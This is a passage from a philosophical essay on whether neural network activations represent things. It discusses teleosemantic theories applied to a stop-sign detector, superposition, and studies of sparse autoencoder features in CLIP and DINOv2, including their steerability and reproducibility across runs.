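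Shea accepts a similar verdict about Swampman, who at first has no settled representational content. According to Landau and Keren, Shea thinks Swampman could acquire content by interacting with his surroundings and learning from feedback. The chance network does not learn, but Landau and Keren also mention design as a source of functions. If engineers noticed that the network detected stop signs and installed it for that reason, its blink could acquire content without any change to its weights.

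Heemskerk avoids the difference between the networks by defining a part's function by what it now contributes to a larger system. Both detectors then represent stop signs and make the same errors if they are part of similar systems. The philosopher Rosa Cao also wants a notion of function that doesn't depend on history, and points out that cognitive scientists freely posit representations without referring to how they evolved.

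Engineering practice supports Heemskerk and Cao on this point. An engineer who received both files without their histories could not tell them apart, and she would repair the response to stickers in the same way in each. If content is supposed to explain what a network does now, it is odd that only one of the two networks has any. But we may also want to know why a network responds to stop signs. The trained one does so because responding to them reduced its error, while the other does so only by luck. A theory designed to answer that question has good reason to treat the two networks differently. An interpretability researcher who accepts such a theory needs the training records as well as the weights to tell whether a response is an error.

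### Whether training is the right kind of selection

Natural selection works on populations in which some organisms leave more offspring than others, whereas gradient descent usually changes a single network that has no offspring. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2026 conference abstract, notes that most theories of representation give natural selection the most prominent role. It adds that it is unclear whether training is genuine learning, or at least the kind of learning that can give states representational functions.

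Coelho Mollo and Millière are more confident. They point out that on some prominent theories, including Shea's, learning is enough even without selection. They also think one can argue that AI systems undergo selection as much as other artefacts do, because people choose between designs. Harding observes that less successful models quickly fall out of use.

A network's lack of offspring seems less important than whether a part's effects explain why it is there. Gradient descent changes each weight to reduce the error, so a weight has its present value partly because of what it contributed to sorting photographs, much as animals have hearts partly because hearts pump blood. This does not give every unit a function, since the initial weights are random and some units may contribute almost nothing.

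The detector's function is harder to identify. It might be to match human labels rather than to detect stop signs, just as the classifier's output "dog" could be about either dogs or the label *dog*.

### Photographs, labels and the world

The conference abstract raises this problem for networks generally. Networks learn from texts and photographs, which are human representations, so they may represent only those texts and photographs and not the world. The abstract considers three responses. Applying existing theories of representation unchanged looks unpromising, because they require direct causal relations to the world and natural selection. Adapting them is plausible, but this would require showing that indirect relations are enough and that training selects for states of the world. Entirely new theories might turn out to be adaptations of existing ones, or might have so little in common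 with cognitive science that its methods would no longer be appropriate.

We need to consider the detector's photographs and labels separately. Light from the sign determines most of what is in a photograph, so the picture records the stickers whether or not the photographer noticed them. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention the argument that images give a network more direct access than language does to properties such as shape. They also argue that indirect contact can be enough. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think about it because others have told them about it. If a chain of testimony can connect thoughts with uranium, a camera should be able to connect a network with a stop sign.

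Labels are harder because they depend on people's judgement. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that CLIP has no representations that refer to the world, because it was trained only to match captions to images, which gave it no function whose success depends on how the world is. They think some language models do have such a function, because people rated their outputs for truthfulness and further training rewarded outputs that people would rate highly.

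StopSignDetector resembles both CLIP and the language model in some ways. Its training rewarded agreement with labels, right or wrong, as CLIP's rewarded agreement with captions. But the people who sorted the photographs were trying to label them correctly, just as the raters were trying to judge whether the language model's statements were true. The contrast between CLIP and the language model is also less sharp than Coelho Mollo and Millière need, because a language model trained on ratings learns from the raters' mistakes too. If the raters' concern for truth is enough to connect a language model with the world, the sorters' concern should do the same for the detector.

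Mounting the detector in a car would not by itself provide a standard of error independent of anyone's labels. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the same point about having a robot carry out a language model's plans, since the robot's success or failure never affects the model's training. If the car adjusted the detector's weights each time the car failed to stop where it should, missing the stickered sign would be a failure by such a standard.

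### Three criteria for a representation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give three criteria, adapted from Harding's, for a pattern of activations to represent a property:

- **Information.** The activations correlate with the property well enough for researchers to train a *probe*, a separate classifier that predicts the property from the activations.
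- **Use.** The network uses this information, so that removing it makes the network perform worse.
- **Misrepresentation.** The activations can misrepresent the property. Researchers can test this by inserting activations that carry the information while the network processes an input without the property, and checking whether it becomes more likely to mistake the input for one that has it.

The detector would probably pass all three tests. A probe could predict from a late layer whether an ordinary photograph shows a stop sign, and removing that information should make the detector sort photographs less accurately. If we copied the layer's activations for a stop sign into the network while it processed a photograph of a tree, the light would blink.

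As with the red unit and the curve detectors, such an intervention shows what the activations do but not what they represent. The light would still blink if the activations represented property S, which the ordinary stop sign has too. To say that the network has *mistaken* the tree for a stop sign, we must already have decided what the blink means.

Harding's original test comes closer to a standard of error. In her example, the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher tests this by changing the activations until probes classify the word as a noun, without changing other information. If the model's output then improves, the model had misrepresented the word. For the stickered sign, we would change the activations until the probes classify it as a stop sign.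 If the output rose from 0.02 to 0.90, the error would fall from about 3.9 to 0.1, and by Harding's definition the original activations would have misrepresented the sign.

But whether a change "improves" an output depends on how we measure the output's quality, and Harding treats that measure as part of the task. For the road authority looking for signs that cars will miss, the same change would make the output worse. Harding says that the tasks we want to explain need not be the ones engineers optimised the model for. We can therefore use her test to find which activations are responsible for an error only once we have a standard from some other source.

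Ayonrinde and Jaburi insist on the third criterion: "To be able to represent, you must be able to misrepresent." *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves and that a list of criteria for recognising representations need not include it. Misrepresenting an advertisement does not by itself explain why a car stopped, since the blink must also control the brakes. But without the third criterion, a researcher could show that activations carry information about stop signs and that the network uses it, and still have no reason to call the response to the stickered sign an error.

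### Whether a reference rule can supply the standard

One possible reference rule is that the detector's blink refers to stop signs. Another, equally well formed, is that the blink refers to things with property S, and under that rule every blink has something to refer to. We need a reason to prefer the first rule, and the theories above are attempts to find one in the detector's history or its place in a larger system.

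Even the right rule does not make the blink in front of the advertisement false, because "stop sign", like "edge", is neither true nor false until someone adds that there is one. The stickered sign is a harder case because the light stays off, so there is no blink that could refer to anything. We can call this an error only if we treat the unlit light as a signal that there is *no* stop sign, or hold that the detector is supposed to blink at every stop sign.

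Cappelen and Dever also treat reference and commitment separately. They use causal history to explain how SmartCredit's output comes to mean "high risk". To explain how the network applies this predicate to Lucie, a customer whose mortgage application the bank rejects, they use the output's function, as teleosemantics does. The same division would suit the detector. Its history would connect the blink with stop signs, and its function would make the blink a signal that the photograph contains one. This signal can be wrong even if the network judges nothing, just as a smoke alarm can fail without having beliefs about fire.

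The light's function is easy to find, because engineers attached it to the network to tell people about stop signs. They did not decide what any of the units inside the network should signal. For one of those units, or the airplane unit in the scene classifier, to be wrong about what is in a photograph, its function has to come from what it contributed during training or from how the rest of the network uses it.

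## Features spread over many units in current vision models

Most explanations so far have assigned one thing to one unit, such as curves to unit 379 of InceptionV1 or airplanes to unit 150 of VGG-16. This doesn't work for *polysemantic* units, which respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore look for features in patterns across a whole layer. But a layer contains infinitely many patterns, and any reference rule or content has to belong to a particular one.

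### Three features in two units

A common explanation of polysemantic units is *superposition*, an idea that Elhage and colleagues developed in 2022. A network can represent more features than it has units if each feature has its own *direction*, a fixed mixture of activations across the units. Suppose a layer has only two units, whose activations may be negative, and has to encode whether the thing in a picture is red, square or striped. Three directions spaced evenly around a circle would do:

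red = (1, 0), square = (−0.5, 0.87), striped = (−0.5, −0.87).

A red circle produces an activation of 1 in the first unit and 0 in the second, and a plain white square produces −0.5 and 0.87. No single label fits the first unit, because its activation is −0.5 for both squares and stripes, and only the second unit's activation differs between them.

A later layer can detect whether the thing is red by multiplying the two activations by the two numbers for red and adding the products. For the red circle, the three directions give 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns the negative results into 0, so the later layer recovers three features from two units without error.

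Features are harder to recover when they occur together. A red square produces the sum of two directions, (0.5, 0.87), and the same calculation then gives only 0.5 for red and 0.5 for square. A striped red square produces (0, 0), the same as a picture with none of the three features. Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at once. It also works better in larger layers. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a layer can encode exponentially many features in this way because their directions need only be *nearly* perpendicular.

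The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that each activation is a sum of a few such directions, and that each direction matches something people can understand. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* stresses that the second claim doesn't follow from the first, because activations might be sums of a few directions even if no one recognises what those directions stand for.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

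In the example, we chose the directions ourselves. To find them in a trained network, researchers often train a small second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, on the first network's activations. The studies below apply it to vision transformers, which hold a vector, or list of numbers, for each patch of the image at every layer. These models include CLIP's image encoder and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels or captions. In the base version of DINOv2, each vector has 768 numbers.

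Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, give the standard equations. Let x be the vector for one patch. The autoencoder first *encodes* it as a much longer list f:

f = max(0, W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc).

Each row of the matrix W_enc produces one entry of f, much as a unit's weights produce its activation. The terms b_dec and b_enc are lists of constants. Most entries of f should come out as 0. The autoencoder then *decodes* f into an approximation of x:

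x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is a direction, and the matching entry of f sets how much of that direction to add. The columns together form the *dictionary*, and researchers call each column, with its entry, a feature. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to reduce the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the entries of f, which are never negative, weighted by λ. Some versions instead keep the k largest entries and set the rest to 0. The vision model's own weights don't change.

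The penalty on entries can lead the autoencoder to learn directions other than the ones the layer uses. Suppose λ is 0.1 and all the constants are 0. If an autoencoder with our three directions encoded the red square perfectly, f would be (1, 1, 0) and the loss would be 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. With a fourth direction, (0.5, 0.87), it could reconstruct the same vector from a single entry of 1, and the loss would be 0.1. If the training pictures contain enough red squares, the autoencoder may well learn a feature for *red square*, even though the layer encodes the colour and the shape separately.

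### Altering features in CLIP and DINOv2

Stevens and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on a late layer of CLIP and named the features by looking at the image patches that activated them most. To alter a feature, they changed its entry in f, decoded the result and added back what the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. Then they ran the rest of the model on the altered vectors.

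Researchers reduced a feature named "blue feathers" in a photograph of a blue jay, and the classification changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In DINOv2, they suppressed a "sand" feature in every patch of a picture. A classifier that labels each region then relabeled the sand as "earth, ground" or "water", while the labels of other regions hardly changed. The names would lead us to expect both results. But the researchers found these features by exploring the dictionary by hand, and they report examples without a success rate. The nutcracker result would also fit the names "blue" and "blue jay's wing".

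A feature name based on a few pictures can also be misleading. One CLIP feature was active for pictures of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not for Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. A DINOv2 feature was also active for the Brazilian pictures, but the photographs that activated it most showed lamps.

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) altered features on a larger scale. They trained an autoencoder with 49,152 features on another version of CLIP. They then set one feature at a time to a very high value in every patch and recorded how the model's probabilities for 5,000 words changed. They call a feature *steerable* if it shifts enough probability onto a few words. Of 12,000 features from a late layer, 1,322 (11%) were steerable. About 100 of these, including a "dragon" feature,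 moved all the probability to one word.

A similar share of single units was steerable. In a sample of a quarter of the units and a quarter of the features, steering units reached about 50 of the words and steering features reached about 550. But the dictionary has 64 times as many features as the layer has units, so the higher count doesn't show that the average feature has a clearer meaning than the average unit.

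Joseph and colleagues also suppressed groups of features to correct a known weakness of CLIP. If someone writes "tiger" across a photograph of something else, CLIP may classify the photograph as a tiger. They selected features that were more active on average when a picture had writing on it, then added others with similar directions. Suppressing these 495 features raised accuracy on one set of such pictures from 54% to 79% and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by only 0.7 percentage points.

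Most features probably don't have names that fit as well as "dragon". *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* applied its caption-based test to 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and image collection. The autoencoders reconstructed at least 89% of the variation in the vectors, but the average correlation between predicted and real activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. The captions may be partly responsible for these low correlations.

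### Whether another training run finds the same features

If a feature belongs to the vision model, an autoencoder that starts from different random weights should find it again. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tested this by pairing the features of different runs so that their directions agreed as closely as possible. They measured agreement by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For a standard type of autoencoder on DINOv2, the average cosine was about 0.5. As a first approximation, they take this to mean that half the features return and half are new. However, the average would also be 0.5 if every feature returned with its direction turned by 60 degrees.

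Their remedy was to keep each direction close to a weighted average of real activation vectors, which raised the average agreement between runs to 0.93. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found that the improvement came from starting every run of the new method with the same dictionary, so that the directions agreed perfectly before training began. Ordinary autoencoders given the same shared start agreed even more closely than the new ones. Their vision test used only photographs of rabbits, but their point applies to any such study: agreement between two runs is evidence about the vision model only if the runs could have disagreed.

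Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared what features do as well as where they point. For each setting, Li trained five autoencoders from different random starts and sampled 640 features. Li removed a feature from every patch and measured the change δ in the vision model's output, then removed its closest match in another run and measured the change δ′. A pair passes if

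Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25,

where the sums run over 500 test images. A match whose removal has the same effect at half the size just passes. SigLIP, in the second row of the table, is a model trained on images and text, like CLIP.

| Vision model and layer | Features in dictionary | Pairs that pass | Features that pass with all four other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
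| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 368 of 640 |

When Li shuffled the matches, no pair passed, so even 12% is far above chance. But pairs with similar directions could still fail, as 208 of the 512 pairs that Li classed as strong matches did in layer 6 of DINOv2. Two features can add the same direction to a vector but be active on different parts of an image. Li also wanted to know whether features that pass keep their names from one run to the next, but too few had names to tell.

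The pass rate also varied with the size of the dictionary. In layer 11 of DINOv2, 41% of pairs passed with 6,144 features, compared with 70% with half as many. Larger dictionaries also tend to divide features more finely, which researchers call *feature splitting*. Williams and colleagues note that researchers have no principled way to choose between these dictionaries. At the extreme, an autoencoder could have a separate feature for every vector it was trained on, which would explain nothing.

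Features that don't recur across runs may still reflect something in the model. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that such features have little effect individually but lie in subspaces that do recur. For example, one run might find the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). No direction appears in both runs, but both pairs span the same plane. The paper also reports that the stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction.

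### The strong feature hypothesis

*The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a post by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, distinguishes the weak claim that some or many of the features a network uses are directions from the strong claim that all or nearly all of them are. If the strong claim is true and every direction has a single meaning that people can understand, a large enough catalogue of directions would describe the network completely. The author accepts the weak claim but doubts that such a catalogue is possible.

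A network may use variables that correspond to nothing in its input. For example, a program that repeats a step may keep count of the repetitions, and we could not discover this by looking at the pictures that activate the counter. A direction may also have different roles in different parts of the computation. In one task, some features in small language models seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, although the texts that activated them most suggested something more specific.

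The post also argues, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system can represent something *tacitly*, without any part of the system standing for it. If a chess program prefers a move because of a search 200 moves deep, the program may have no part that encodes the reason. This idea is more radical than Evans's account of tacit knowledge, which required an underlying state for each word.

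The experiments on CLIP and DINOv2 are good evidence for the weak claim. Suppressing "sand" changes the label of the sandy region and little else, which would be hard to explain if directions were only an artefact of the autoencoder. But the strong claim is about everything a network represents, so successful examples cannot establish it. The 89% of features that were not steerable do not refute it either. Joseph and colleagues suggest that some of these may work only together with others, or may concern things the vocabulary has no word for.

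Correctly predicting the effect of removing a feature does not show that the network itself uses that feature. The red square in the earlier example has the vector (0.5, 0.87). Subtracting the *red* direction leaves (−0.5, 0.87), so later layers will detect a square that isn't red. Subtracting the *red square* direction leaves (0, 0), so they will detect neither red nor a square. We can predict both results from the names of the directions, although we built the layer from separate directions for colour and shape.

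New combinations are a better test, as they were for the networks that labelled coloured shapes. If the layer has a direction for green, we can predict its vector for a green square before the network has been given one, but only if we describe the layer in terms of separate colours and shapes. According to the post, an autoencoder with too many features could learn a separate feature for each of the nine coloured shapes, even when the network has only six directions.

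### What the reference rule would belong to

A reference rule for "blue feathers" has to specify what refers to blue feathers. If anything in CLIP does, it is a direction in x, and its function would have to come from how later layers respond to it. The entry in f can't refer to blue feathers for CLIP, because CLIP never computes it. Researchers trained the autoencoder after CLIP, so CLIP's training could not have given the entry a function, and no later layer of CLIP uses it.

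We could accept only directions that recur in every run, such as the 368 of 640 in Li's most favourable setting. This would exclude directions that arise only from a particular starting point, but not those that arise from biases of the method. For instance, every run might produce a direction for *red square* because all runs use the same penalty and pictures. Treating a recurring subspace as the bearer would avoid some arbitrary choices but make the rule less specific. The rule might assign information about colour and shape to a plane without assigning either to a direction.

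Fel, Wang and colleagues suggest that a concept in DINOv2 may be a bounded region around a typical example rather than a direction. They propose that a patch's vector combines positions relative to such examples, such as a rabbit among animals and brown among colours. If so, the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds would be the wrong kind of thing to represent concepts.

Williams and colleagues reject the idea that a network has one true decomposition. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and they allow different answers for different purposes. One researcher might then find a "bird" feature where another, with a larger dictionary, finds "blue feathers", and both could be right, just as two maps of different scales can be. Egan, who treats content as a gloss, could easily accept this. Someone who thinks a network's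 history determines what its states represent would find it harder to accept, since the history is the same whichever dictionary we use.

If the directions have contents, we also need to know whether an error is in the vision model or in our method of reading it. The layer's vector for a striped red square is (0, 0), so no later layer could recover the three features, and the error is in the layer. For the plain red square, the vector still contains both features at full strength, but our simple calculation gives only half of each. An autoencoder can underestimate features in the same way, so a weak entry in f may be an error in the autoencoder rather than in the vision model.

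In one case, however, content does better than a reference rule alone. Fel, Wang and colleagues built a dictionary of 32,000 features for DINOv2 and found that classification relies partly on "Elsewhere" features, which are active everywhere except on the object. Suppose such a feature is active on the grass around a rabbit. If an activation refers to something at its own position, this one can refer only to the grass. Content such as *there is a rabbit in this picture, but not here* fits the feature's role in classification, and it can be false. If the feature is also active in pictures without rabbits, the simpler content *no rabbit here* would be enough. Either way, the content includes a negation, which a rule pairing activations with things can't express.

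A response rule avoids most of these difficulties. The equation for f gives the exact condition under which each feature becomes active, and two runs with different dictionaries give two sets of true rules. Response rules were also enough for choosing which features to suppress in the pictures with writing on them, since Joseph and colleagues only had to compare activations and directions. But every direction in the layer has a response rule, including many that don't affect the output. A researcher could ignore the autoencoder and state the rules for the layer's own units, but she would have no simple way to describe what DINOv2 loses when "sand" is suppressed. To decide which directions are worth describing, she needs experiments that alter them, and the results will be the same whether or not she thinks the directions represent anything.
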